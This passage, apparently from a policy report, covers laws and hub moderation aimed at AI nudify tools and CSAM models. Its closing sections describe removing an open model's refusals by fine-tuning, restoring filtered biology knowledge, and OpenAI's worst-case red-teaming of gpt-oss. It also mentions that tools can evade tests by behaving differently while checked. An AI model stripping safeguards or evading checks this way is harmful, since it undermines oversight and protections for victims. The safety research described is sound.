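Britain's Online Safety Act requires sites to assess the risk of illegal content and remove it quickly once they know about it. The Act can apply to foreign and free services, and its definition of content includes "data of any description", which plainly covers a model file. But content is illegal under the Act only if it amounts to a criminal offence, and the offence of sharing intimate images concerns photographs and films. So the Act again doesn't cover the neighbour's adapter, unless another law makes the model itself illegal,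 as Britain's offence for abuse-image models is designed to do. In February 2026 the British government announced a 48-hour limit for removing reported intimate images. The maximum fine under the Act is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so for Hugging Face it exceeds the DSA's.

An American or British victim can demand the removal of each picture, but generally has to rely on the hub's own policy to get the adapter taken down.

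### Six tools a hub could use

Hugging Face could enforce its policy more actively without any new law. All of the available methods are imperfect.

| Tool | Main cost | Who suffers by mistake | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File fingerprints | Keeping an accurate list | Almost nobody, if the list is right | Altering the file |
| Gated downloads | An extra step for every user | Harmless users, slightly | Getting a copy from someone with access |
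| Verified uploaders | An identity check for each person | People with good reasons to stay anonymous | Using someone else's identity |
| Scanning of labels | Human review of what the scan finds | Namesakes, satirists and safety researchers | An uninformative name |
| Automatic tests of Spaces | Building the tests and keeping them current | Makers of general-purpose editors and consensual adult tools | Making the tool behave differently during tests |
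| Suspending frequent redistributors | Staff time for warnings and appeals | People who rely on the account's harmless files | A new account |

The most precise of these is the file fingerprint, the hash that helped to trace Civitai's deleted models, but it catches only exact copies. A hub could instead compare the numbers inside the files. If a and b are lists of the changes that two adapters make to the same base model, their similarity is

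(a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which equals 1 when the changes are identical and stays close to 1 for a lightly edited copy. Two adapters that different people trained separately should usually score much lower, even if both depict the same actress. This method would therefore catch re-uploads but not new work, and a hub would have to experiment to find a sensible cut-off. Tracing which models descend from a deleted one would help too. Berkouk and Charles (2025), in *Open source AI project*, describe work on such family trees at the French data protection authority.

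Owners of models on Hugging Face can already gate them, requiring visitors to log in, share contact details and accept conditions before downloading. A hub could make gating mandatory for image generators that readily make nudes. This would deter some casual users and leave a record for investigators, but a disposable email address would make the record nearly useless. Anyone with access could also pass the file to others.

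Verifying uploaders would do more to narrow the enforcement gap, since the neighbour would have somebody to sue. At an assumed $1.50 per check, verifying all 18 million users would cost $27 million, or 18% of a year's revenue. Checking only people who upload image adapters would cost far less. But the hub would hold identity documents that thieves would want, and some researchers and political satirists would stop uploading. The DSA already requires online marketplaces to identify traders who sell to consumers, but this duty doesn't cover hobbyists who give adapters away, because they are not traders.

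Scanning names, tags and descriptions is cheap, but rare violations lead to many false alarms. Suppose 5,000 of 3 million models break the policy, and a scanner catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags

0.9 × 5,000 + 0.01 × 2,995,000 = 4,500 + 29,950 = 34,450

models, of which only 13% are violations. Automatic deletion would be a disaster for the other 87%. Human review is affordable, however. At five minutes a file, one person could check them all in about a year and a half. The assumed 90% is probably generous, because people who re-upload banned adapters already hide the names.

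A scan of the weights would be harder to evade. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes ways to infer, without generating any images, whether someone has fine-tuned an image generator on abusive ones. This matters for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) because a moderator who generated it to test a model might commit a crime. The proposal combines several kinds of analysis of a model's internal workings but still needs controlled experiments, so a hub can't rely on it yet.

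### The August prototype

AI Forensics responded to the claim of technical impossibility by building an automatic test for Spaces. Bouchaud and Faddoul describe its logic. The test sends a Space a picture of a person and checks what comes back. One program looks for sexual content and another measures whether the face is still the same. If x is the original picture and y the result, the test flags the Space when

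face similarity(x, y) ≥ τ and sexual content(y) ≥ ν,

where τ and ν are thresholds that the tester chooses. Checking only for nudity would catch every adult art tool. Adding the comparison of faces narrows the test to tools that can undress a particular person.

By August the system had found several such Spaces on Hugging Face. The note gives no error rates, so it shows that the method can work but not how well. Bouchaud and Faddoul concede that their face threshold is arbitrary and that nudity detectors miss some abuse, such as sexualised poses in which the victim stays dressed. The test also misses tools that make a celebrity's likeness from a name alone, though the researchers report that 96% of the non-consensual requests to their own Spaces concerned people who were not public figures. It also can't determine whether the person in a picture has consented. A capable general-purpose editor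 will fail the test even if most of its users only want to remove backgrounds, so before disabling the editor, a hub should ask its author to add a filter.

Testing 100,000 Spaces for ten seconds each would take about 280 hours of graphics-card time, or roughly $280 at a dollar an hour. Keeping up with evasion would cost more. A dishonest author could change a Space after it passed, as happened with the disguised apps after Apple approved them, so the hub would need to repeat the tests without warning. Even so, testing is the most promising of the six tools for Spaces, because the result depends on what a program does rather than what its author calls it.

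Suspending frequent redistributors works better against stored files than against Spaces. Suspending one account can also remove thousands of harmless files, as with the large accounts that repackage uncensored language models. A hub could more narrowly target the 424 accounts that Wang and colleagues linked to archived adapters, but it would still have to check what each one holds. The DSA's duty to suspend repeat offenders would seldom apply to people who redistribute uncensored language models, because those models are generally legal.

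### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed in early September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times the hub's annual revenue (Fortune, 2026). According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*, that total includes up to $1 billion in shares to keep employees, and the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. Hugging Face remains independent for now.

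The sale would not change the hub's legal duties, but the hub could afford more and its owner would have more to lose. Nvidia, which would pay 86 times the hub's revenue to buy it, could afford a few dozen moderators. It has promised more support for safety and evaluation, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*, but the company has not said whether this includes moderating intimate images. A victim with a valid claim could be sure of collecting damages. Regulators might also argue that the 6% limit on DSA fines should apply to Nvidia's turnover instead of the hub's, which would make the maximum fine many times larger. The DSA refers to the turnover of "the provider", and whether that includes a parent company is open to dispute.

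Nvidia has reasons both to keep the hub open and to police it. It sells the graphics cards people use to train and run open models, so it profits when more people download those models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the hub "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem", DW reports. Strict identity checks would fit badly with that promise. A critic quoted in another Fortune (2026) article expects Nvidia to favour its own products as gatekeeper because of "the dynamics of ownership". But Nvidia also sells to governments and banks, so it has more reason than a start-up to avoid a scandal about child abuse images. It might overreact, as the payment card companies did, and remove lawful adult work along with the abuse.

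### Would people simply go elsewhere?

The usual objection to stricter rules for hubs is that the files would move to Chinese hubs, file-sharing networks and private chat groups. The archivists who moved Civitai's adapters to Hugging Face could move them again. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) identified nearly 200 undressing programs, along with free face-swapping models, that let people without technical skills make fake nudes within minutes. Indicator calls nudifiers "as entrenched as ever" even though the largest deepfake pornography site closed in 2025.

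But that site mainly distributed finished videos, so its closure did not take a tool away from anyone. The objection also assumes that most users are as determined as the archivists. Kamachee and colleagues found that sexual AI videos come disproportionately from a small number of models, and that people mostly get modified versions of those models from a few hubs, although many alternatives exist. The OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) summarises a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found that YouTube and X had directed more than 5.7 million users to undressing apps in about four months. Some of those users would have found the apps anyway, but following a link from a video takes less determination than searching hidden archives.

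IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), from the British charity that finds and removes such images online, attributes the growth in AI-made abuse imagery to "the availability and ease of tools". This is the judgement of experienced analysts, not a measured effect. AI Forensics' own Spaces provide more direct evidence. An unknown and unadvertised tool received hundreds of requests within a week, perhaps from hundreds of people, because it was free and took only a click to reach.

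Displacement is probably strongest for stored files and weakest for Spaces. Someone who loses an adapter needs only another copy, while someone who loses a free Space has to buy a suitable graphics card and learn to use it, or switch to an undressing app. Many would choose the app. If it charges, its operator is a business that app stores, advertisers and courts can pursue, so displacement moves some of the abuse from a gap in the law to an area where the law plainly applies.

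Researchers and police can see less when files move into private groups. AI Forensics could count filters and requests only because Hugging Face is open to everyone. This loss of visibility is a good reason for the hub to keep records of what it removes and share them with investigators, but a weak reason to keep running undressing tools for strangers. Hugging Face could also measure displacement itself by adding filters to one group of image-editing Spaces at a time and counting how many of the blocked requests reappeared on the others.

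## The EU ban on undressing tools and the British offence for abuse-image models

Hubs largely decide for themselves whether to remove free undressing tools. EU and British lawmakers have tried instead to ban the tools themselves. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or that make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A British bill goes further on CSAM by making it a crime merely to possess a model adapted to produce it.

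Although neither law includes a price or a revenue threshold, the EU ban is part of the AI Act, whose definitions depend on commercial activity. The British offence is part of ordinary criminal law, which has no such condition.

### What the EU prohibits

The European Union added two points to the AI Act's list of banned practices. Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that make child sexual abuse material, with an exception for people who have a lawful reason under national law. Both points prohibit placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it.

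Article 5(1a) then narrows the ban on supply. Let M mean that someone places the system on the market or puts it into service, and I that making the banned material is its intended purpose. Let F mean that such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome "without requiring significant technical modification", and S that the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The law prohibits supply if

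M ∧ [I ∨ (F ∧ ¬S)],

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A purpose-built nudifier fails on I alone. A general image generator is illegal only if it can foreseeably make such pictures and lacks good safeguards.

The ban on use is narrower and applies only when a deployer uses a system for the purpose of making the banned material. Recital 12, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, confirms that using a badly protected generator for lawful pictures or producing a nude by accident does not break the rule.

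The same recital lists the intimate parts, which include exposed buttocks and female breasts. It excludes cartoons and partly nude pictures that reveal none of the listed parts. Many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January 2026 would therefore fall outside the ban, although the scandal over them helped bring it about. Article 5(1b) also excludes edits that do not make an existing picture more revealing or explicit, so sharpening a leaked nude photograph does not breach the ban, though it may well breach other laws.

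### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a business, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to most businesses and the lower to small and medium-sized ones, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A firm with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000, or about 26 days of sales. The nudifier businesses whose income Indicator estimated in 2025 are roughly this size, since the 18 sites together took at most $36 million a year. An order to withdraw the tool should worry such a firm more than the fine. A hobbyist who runs no business has no turnover, so the €35 million limit would nominally apply, although any fine has to be proportionate.

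National authorities enforce most of the ban. In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI work (Köver 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). The EU's AI Office supervises some systems itself, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The European Commission says that individuals can also enforce the ban directly in court.

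Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that most of the biggest nudifier sites were still reachable from at least two EU countries on the ban's first day. One day is too short to judge enforcement, and outsiders could not verify the sites' safeguards, but the operators had known the start date since July.

### Applying the ban from base model to private user

The table applies the ban to the neighbour's case and to the businesses around it.

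| | Does the ban apply? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Base image model that a company publishes | Possibly | Whether the release is an "AI system", and its safeguards |
| Free adapter of the neighbour | Probably not | The maker supplies nothing commercially, and an adapter is only a component |
| Hosted undressing app | Yes, in almost every case | Its purpose, and whether it reliably obtains consent |
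| Hub that stores the adapter | Not directly | The uploader, not the hub, is the potential provider |
| Private user at home | Probably not | The definition of a deployer |

The EU ban applies most simply to hosted apps. It covers operators outside the EU, even those that charge nothing, as long as the supply is commercial and reaches the EU market. An app intended for intimate pictures can stay legal only if it reliably collects proof that the person shown has agreed. Having the customer tick a box that says "I have permission" would hardly meet that standard.

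The first difficulty in applying the ban to the base model is that Article 5 covers AI systems. Under recital 97 of the original AI Act, a model is a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act makes the same distinction elsewhere. Conventus Law notes that the transparency duties of Article 50 apply to systems, while Article 53 regulates general-purpose models. A bare file of weights is therefore probably not an AI system. But recital 12 mentions "open-source releases" when discussing reasonable safeguards, so the legislature evidently expected the ban to cover some of them. Both recitals could fit if weights published with ready-to-run software count as a system and weights alone count as a component. A developer could then avoid the ban by publishing only the weights and leaving others to write a short program that runs them.

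If the release does count as a system, whether the ban applies will usually depend on whether fake nudes are foreseeable and whether the safeguards are adequate, because companies rarely intend their generators for that use. Seven of the nine image-editing models that AI Forensics tested undressed a woman at the first request, which makes the outcome easy to foresee. Recital 12 lists acceptable safeguards, including clean training data, refusal training, filters and abuse detection. The developer of an open-weight model can build in the first two, but filters and abuse detection require control over the running system. The recital allows for this by requiring a provider to correct reported misuse only as far as is reasonable given how it released the system.

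### What is a significant technical modification?

The words "without requiring significant technical modification" determine how far a developer has to anticipate adapters. Uploading a photograph and typing a request does not modify the generator. Loading a ready-made adapter takes a few clicks, and training a new one takes about fifteen minutes on a home graphics card. These changes are trivial in effort and computing but large in effect, because an adapter lets a generator that had no information about the neighbour draw the neighbour in any scene.

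Developers must guard against adapters if these count as insignificant modifications, although they can't predict which ones people will make. If adapters count as significant, the developer is not responsible for what they add. Köver writes that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is then liable for the result as a new system. That liability applies to a company that modifies a model and sells access to it. But a hobbyist who gives the modified model away has still not placed it on the market in the Act's sense, so responsibility may pass from the developer to someone the Act doesn't cover.

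The wording about modification applies only to the rule for general-purpose systems, so it does not itself exempt the hobbyist. A tool intended for making fake nudes breaks the ban however much technical work it needs. The hobbyist falls outside the ban because an earlier condition, M, is not met.

### Whether the hobbyist gets out again

Alexandersson (2026), a Swedish digital-rights writer, takes a stricter view in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*. He first says it is not obvious whether the ban covers distributing weights, but then says that anyone who makes an adapter for undressing people is the provider of a prohibited system and that uploading it is illegal. He is right that the AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover banned practices, but losing that exemption does not make free sharing a commercial activity.

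Intention could also be hard to prove. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends largely on how its provider describes it in instructions and advertising. If an adapter for generating images of the neighbour had a page that showed clothed portraits and didn't mention sex, it would appear to be meant for making portraits. To prove otherwise, the authority would need other evidence, such as the maker's messages or requests from customers.

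The Act could cover hobbyists in one way that does not depend on commerce. If assembling an image generator at home for one's own use counts as putting it into service, anyone who does so to make fake nudes breaches the ban. A court might accept this argument because the amendment is meant to protect victims. The court would then have to explain why the Act prohibits assembling the generator but not running it.

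Running an undressing tool for personal use falls outside the ban because Article 5(1a) refers to "the deployer", and the AI Act defines that term to exclude personal, non-professional use. Alexandersson writes that using such a tool to generate pictures on a home computer is now a direct breach of the law, but he does not address this definition. The best argument for his view is that recital 12 describes deployers who get around safeguards, which sounds more like a hobbyist than a business. However, a recital cannot override a definition in the Act itself.

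Someone who posts the picture has a weaker claim to personal use. Conventus Law reports that under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on Article 50, a person who shares a deepfake of a local mayor on social media to criticise the mayor's decisions could not rely on personal use. If the same reading applies to Article 5, a person who posts a fake nude of a politician is a deployer. It is less clear whether someone who sends a picture of a neighbour to three friends is also a deployer, because that picture has nothing to do with public debate. The reading does not cover someone who makes a picture and keeps it.

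### Hubs, gateway pages and the draft guidelines

The ban could still affect a hub indirectly, since hosts in the EU have to act on reports of illegal material. But the same file could be illegal if a business uploaded it and legal if a hobbyist did, so a moderator would have to find out which the uploader was before deciding whether to remove it.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, urge the EU to apply the ban to the misuse of open-weight models and to "gateway" sites. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 who were depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Of these, 46 were women, or one in six of the Parliament's women. Only eight had manipulated sexual pictures online at the time, about one woman in 35. Another 22 had a gateway page, which put a link to an undressing tool beside the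 politician's portrait or biography. Such a page contains no AI system, so the ban's wording covers the linked tool but not the page itself.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day the ban began to apply, and is taking comments until January 8, 2027. The draft supplements its 2025 *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which have separate sections on personal activity and open-source licences but predate this ban. The Commission can use guidelines to settle matters of degree, such as which safeguards are adequate or whether loading an adapter is a significant modification, but not to change the definitions of a deployer or of placing on the market. It will remain unclear whether those definitions exclude hobbyists until the Court of Justice decides a case or the legislature amends them.

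For now, the gap is left to national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives every member state until June 2027 to criminalise producing a sexual deepfake and making it accessible to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive does not require them to punish someone who makes such an image and keeps it private. Schwarzwälder Bote's *EU verbietet ab Mittwoch KI-Systeme für sexualisierte Deepfakes* reports that Germany intends to go further and punish the making of such images.

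### The British offence for abuse-image models

British law has treated realistic computer-made abuse images much like photographs since the 1990s, so it already covered a person who generated CSAM at home. It did not cover the model, because a file of weights contains no picture. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, fills that gap with an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a CSAM generator, punishable by up to five years in prison.

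The British definition avoids the difficulty over AI systems because it covers any thing, including a program or information in electronic form, that somebody made or adapted for creating CSAM or helping to create it. An adapter therefore qualifies even without a base model. The offence doesn't require commercial activity, and possession is enough, so it covers a person who only downloads the file as well as the person who trained it.

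The words "made or adapted" limit the offence. The government said it was targeting models "optimised" for CSAM, and a general image generator is not optimised for it, even if someone could misuse it. An adapter trained on abuse images clearly qualifies. An adapter trained on ordinary photographs of a particular child is a harder case, because a grandparent might own a technically identical file for innocent reasons. Prosecutors would have to prove its purpose from chats, saved requests or the pictures it had produced. A model built for adult pornography that can also make CSAM would be an even harder case.

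A safety researcher who tested whether a model could make CSAM would have committed a crime if it did. In November 2025 the British government added a power to authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests. Unauthorised researchers, including most volunteers who maintain open models, would still have to avoid them.

The House of Lords was examining the bill in early 2026. Courts cannot apply such an offence to conduct before it comes into force, but a person who still has a model file on that day is in possession of it. The offence could therefore cover models that people have been collecting since 2022.

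### British offences involving adults

The CSAM offence would not apply because the neighbour is an adult. Another offence, in force in England and Wales since February 2026, covers anyone who creates a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asks someone else to create one, unless they reasonably believed that the person depicted had consented. It applies to a user who generates one picture at home and shows it to nobody, a case the EU's ban probably misses. It also applies to a customer who orders an image on a forum.

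This offence concerns images, so training an adapter is not in itself a crime under it. But people who train an adapter usually test it, and a single nude test picture would be enough for an offence. Makers who produced only clothed portraits might still be liable under the general law on assisting crime, if prosecutors could prove they believed others would use the file to make fake nudes.

In January 2026, after the Grok scandal, the technology secretary Liz Kendall said that the government would also use the Crime and Policing Bill to ban the supply of nudification tools. Her announcement referred to companies, but a ban on "supply" would also cover volunteers who give tools away, unless it were limited to supply "in the course of business". The CSAM offence does not include that condition.

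### Evidence that offenders fine-tune open models

The case for criminalising models rests heavily on evidence from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), whose analysts are among the few people outside the police who may lawfully examine this material. In the autumn of 2023 they studied one dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-made images in a month. They assessed the 11,108 images that seemed most likely to be criminal and found that 2,978 (27%) were criminal. Forum users discussed open-weight generators they could run at home and exchanged versions fine-tuned to produce abuse images.

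By July 2024 the IWF had also found a page of links to fine-tuned models of 128 named victims of past abuse, the closest documented parallel to the neighbour's adapter. Someone had collected images of a child whom police had already rescued and turned them into a file that could produce any number of new ones. At least one such model was free, and nobody needed to sell anything to make or share it.

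IWF analysts confirmed 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. The analysts work from public reports and their own searches, so the totals depend partly on where they look, and one large collection can shift them. More searching alone is unlikely to explain a 265-fold increase, particularly because capable video generators became free to download during the same period. The figures count files rather than offenders, and a finished video seldom reveals which model made it. The models and advice that offenders share prove that fine-tuning happens, but not what proportion of the videos it accounts for.

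### Prosecutions, and how police found the suspects

Courts in several countries have dealt with individuals who made sexual images with AI or similar software.

| Case | What happened | How the person came to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh Nelson, England | 18 years in prison, October 2024, for offences that included turning photographs of real children into abuse images | He offered his work to an undercover officer in an online chat |
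| Operation Cumberland, led by Denmark | 25 arrests and 273 identified suspects by February 2025 | The main suspect ran a website where customers paid a token sum for access |
| Anthony Rotondo, Australia | Civil penalty of A$343,500, September 2025, for deepfakes of prominent women | He posted them on a public website |
| Steven Anderegg, United States | Federal charges, May 2024 | Instagram reported messages he had allegedly sent to a 15-year-old |

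All four came to police attention because they sold, posted or sent something. Nelson and the main Danish suspect took money, but Anderegg is not accused of selling anything, so criminal law can reach people without a business. It reaches them much less reliably when they share nothing, because police find someone who makes pictures on a disconnected computer mainly by chance, for example when officers seize the machine for another reason or a relative finds the files. The number of prosecutions therefore indicates how often people share these images but is a poor measure of how many people generate them.

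The Anderegg case also tests how far the law may go. Prosecutors accuse Anderegg of using an open-weight image generator at home to make thousands of sexual images of children who do not exist. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending obscene material to a minor. In February 2025 Judge James Peterson, of the federal court in western Wisconsin, dismissed the possession charge and let the others proceed.

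The judge's reasoning followed from three Supreme Court decisions. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that the government may not punish people for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish private possession of child pornography, because the market for it harms the children in the pictures. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it refused to extend that reasoning to images made without real children, which the government may ban only if they are obscene. If Anderegg's images showed no real child, *Stanley* protected his possession of them at home. Prosecutors appealed, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

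The ruling would not protect a person who makes sexual images of an actual child. Federal law treats a picture altered to show an identifiable child as child pornography, and appeals courts have generally upheld this because the child suffers a real injury. Federal law protects adults much less. The Take It Down Act punishes people who publish intimate deepfakes, but not those who only make and keep them. An American version of the British offence of possessing a model would be open to a further challenge, because a model is further removed from any victim than a picture is.

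### Objections to banning tools and private acts

AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, warns against making developers of open-source models liable for every misuse by strangers, Köver reports. It fears that this would stifle free research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. The EU's text partly addresses this concern because it requires reasonable safeguards rather than perfect ones. A small developer still can't know in advance what an authority will call adequate, and may decide not to publish. The British offence poses less of this risk because it applies to tools that somebody made or adapted for abuse, but it doesn't cover a general generator that lacks safeguards.

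Alexandersson objects that a tool can't determine whether the person in a picture has consented, so providers will block too much to avoid enormous fines. That will happen to some extent. Large companies already refuse to produce nude pictures of anyone who looks real, including the customer. The loss is modest for general image editors, whose users mostly want something else, but greater for lawful adult businesses, which will have to build a system for verifying consent or close.

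The EU's adult ban protects only identifiable people, so researchers can still legally test undressing tools with a picture of a woman who does not exist, as AI Forensics did. For CSAM, recital 13 accepts testing a system's compliance as a legitimate use, but the defence depends on each country's law, so a researcher could be protected in one member state and suspected of a crime in another.

According to recital 14, the ban limits freedom of expression only narrowly because it covers only realistic, intimate depictions of real people who have not agreed. Satirists can still draw a minister naked in a cartoon, but they can't make a convincing fake nude photograph of one, even with an obvious political point. Much of the harm to the person depends on viewers believing the picture, whereas the joke does not, though a satirist might call the restriction a real loss.

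Offences of possession and private creation raise a harder question about searches, because police must look inside a computer to prove that someone has a forbidden model. The more the law depends on private files, the stronger the pressure to scan devices routinely. The British bill also lets border officers require a person to unlock a phone for inspection if they reasonably suspect that person of posing a sexual risk to children. Supporters can answer that this requires suspicion of a particular person, as an ordinary search does, and that police already search computers for abuse images. That reply is persuasive for models that generate child abuse images, but less so for a fake nude of an adult that nobody else has seen, where the intrusion on the suspect is certain and the victim may never learn of the picture. A sensible rule would let police search after a complaint or a leak, but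 not in the hope of finding something.

### When users stop sharing

Open Measures, an organisation that monitors online platforms, reports that some people now make images in private as the penalties for sharing them grow. The size of this shift is unknown because monitoring can pick up what people say about their habits but can't count the images they no longer post.

Offenders have an incentive to keep images private because it lowers their chance of being caught. The expected sentence is that chance multiplied by the time they would spend in prison. With invented figures, a person who shares images and has a 5% chance of being caught and serving five years has an expected sentence of three months. If keeping the images at home reduces the chance to 0.1%, the expected sentence for the same offence falls to less than two days. Doubling the maximum sentence would double both figures and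 leave their ratio unchanged.

Even if the law only drove every maker of fake nudes into private, victims would be far better off than when people freely exchange adapters on a public hub. A picture that nobody shares does not reach the victim's employer, classmates or family, and exposure to them causes much of the harm. But private collections leak, and some people use unshared images for blackmail. Keeping images private reduces the harm less for CSAM, because a model of a real victim exploits that child's abuse again whether or not the user publishes the result.

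Most people who want to make images at home still have to get a base model, and perhaps an adapter, from someone else, and that exchange leaves traces that private use does not. An offence of supplying the tool can therefore be enforced more often than an offence of using it, provided the law covers people who supply it for free.

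## Safeguards built in before a model is released

People who make fake nudes or malware at home usually start from a base model that a company trained. The company can't supervise them, but it chose what the model learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the motive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Against people who have both, how well a safeguard holds up depends largely on whether the model still has the dangerous ability.

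### What a fine-tune uncovers and what it adds

When hobbyists remove a chatbot's refusals, they uncover abilities that the model gained in its original training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around such abilities. A little more training can remove the wrapper and quickly restore the old ability.

Adding something the model never had takes new data, and the amount varies enormously. Teaching a model virology would take far more than 20 examples, but about 20 photographs are enough for the neighbour's face, because an image generator can already draw faces and needs only the details of one more.

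| Harm | What the base model contributes | What people add later | What a developer could leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam emails | Fluent, persuasive writing | Removal of refusals | Very little, since honest letters need the same skill |
| Hacking | Programming skill and security knowledge | Removal of refusals, if the model refuses at all | Security material, but not programming |
| Help with a biological weapon | Specialist facts, if the training data contained them | Removal of refusals, or the missing facts | The specialist facts |
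| Sexual deepfake of the neighbour | Realistic people, and nudity if the training data contained it | The neighbour's face | Nudity, but not the face |

Biological weapons are therefore the most promising case for filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material from the data before training the model.

### Filtering out biology

A training set holds hundreds of millions of documents or more, too many for people to read. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, built a two-stage filter. They had a language model list key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 scientific documents on topics related to biological threats. A simple program searched every training document for these terms and kept the roughly 92% that contained few or none. The team then used a small classifier, which they had trained on 198,184 labelled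 examples, to estimate how likely each remaining document was to contain risky material, and dropped those that scored above a cut-off. The classifier is meant to keep harmless text that contains the key terms, such as a hospital leaflet about infections. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The team then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). One was trained on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, the team removed every document that the key terms had caught, without using the classifier. This removed about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a final stage. For another model, the team used the classifier in the final stage only, which reduced the share removed there to 5%.

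To measure the effect, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test on biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge, reading and common sense.

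The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled one of the best of these added safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge. Filtering therefore makes hobbyists less likely to remove a safeguard by accident.

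### When someone supplies the missing facts

Filtering failed when the researchers put the facts in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The models trained on filtered data answered well. A model that can search the web could find such text itself.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that people who can find the text could read it without a model's help. That is only partly reassuring, because a novice may find a paper but not understand it, and chatbots explain difficult texts well. The experiment did not measure this kind of help, since the researchers chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the summary. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, did block the answers. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both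 retrained the model and supplied the text.

The retraining took about 17 hours on two data-centre cards, which comes to $136 at an assumed $4 an hour for each card. Suitable data costs far more. The researchers used an existing collection, which together with the test had cost its creators over $200,000. They estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to build one.

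That is a serious obstacle for someone working alone, but only one person has to overcome it. If someone spends $50,000 restoring the knowledge and 1,000 people download the result for free, the cost comes to $50 per download. Filtering therefore works best when anyone who could afford to restore an ability would not want to share it. Someone planning a biological attack has good reason to keep the restored model secret, but hobbyists who restore an image generator's ability to draw nudes often upload the result.

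The models in the study were also small, hadn't been trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains. Filtering also seems to work only for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. Two other teams filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to help criminals, doesn't depend on specific facts that a filter could remove.

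### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before OpenAI released the open-weight language model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers made the most dangerous versions of the model that they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods, which are probably better than most attackers'.

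Researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking. On one written biology test, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the experts' score of about 20%. A developer that tested only the version it was about to release would have missed this capability.

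In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3, one of the company's closed models, on one test and lower on the rest. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a leading Chinese open model that could search the web. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The version trained for hacking hardly improved on the original. The original had never refused the hacking tests, so refusals had not been hiding any ability, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as giving up too early. None of the models, including o3, could break into the simulated networks without hints.

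OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the level the company calls "High", at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

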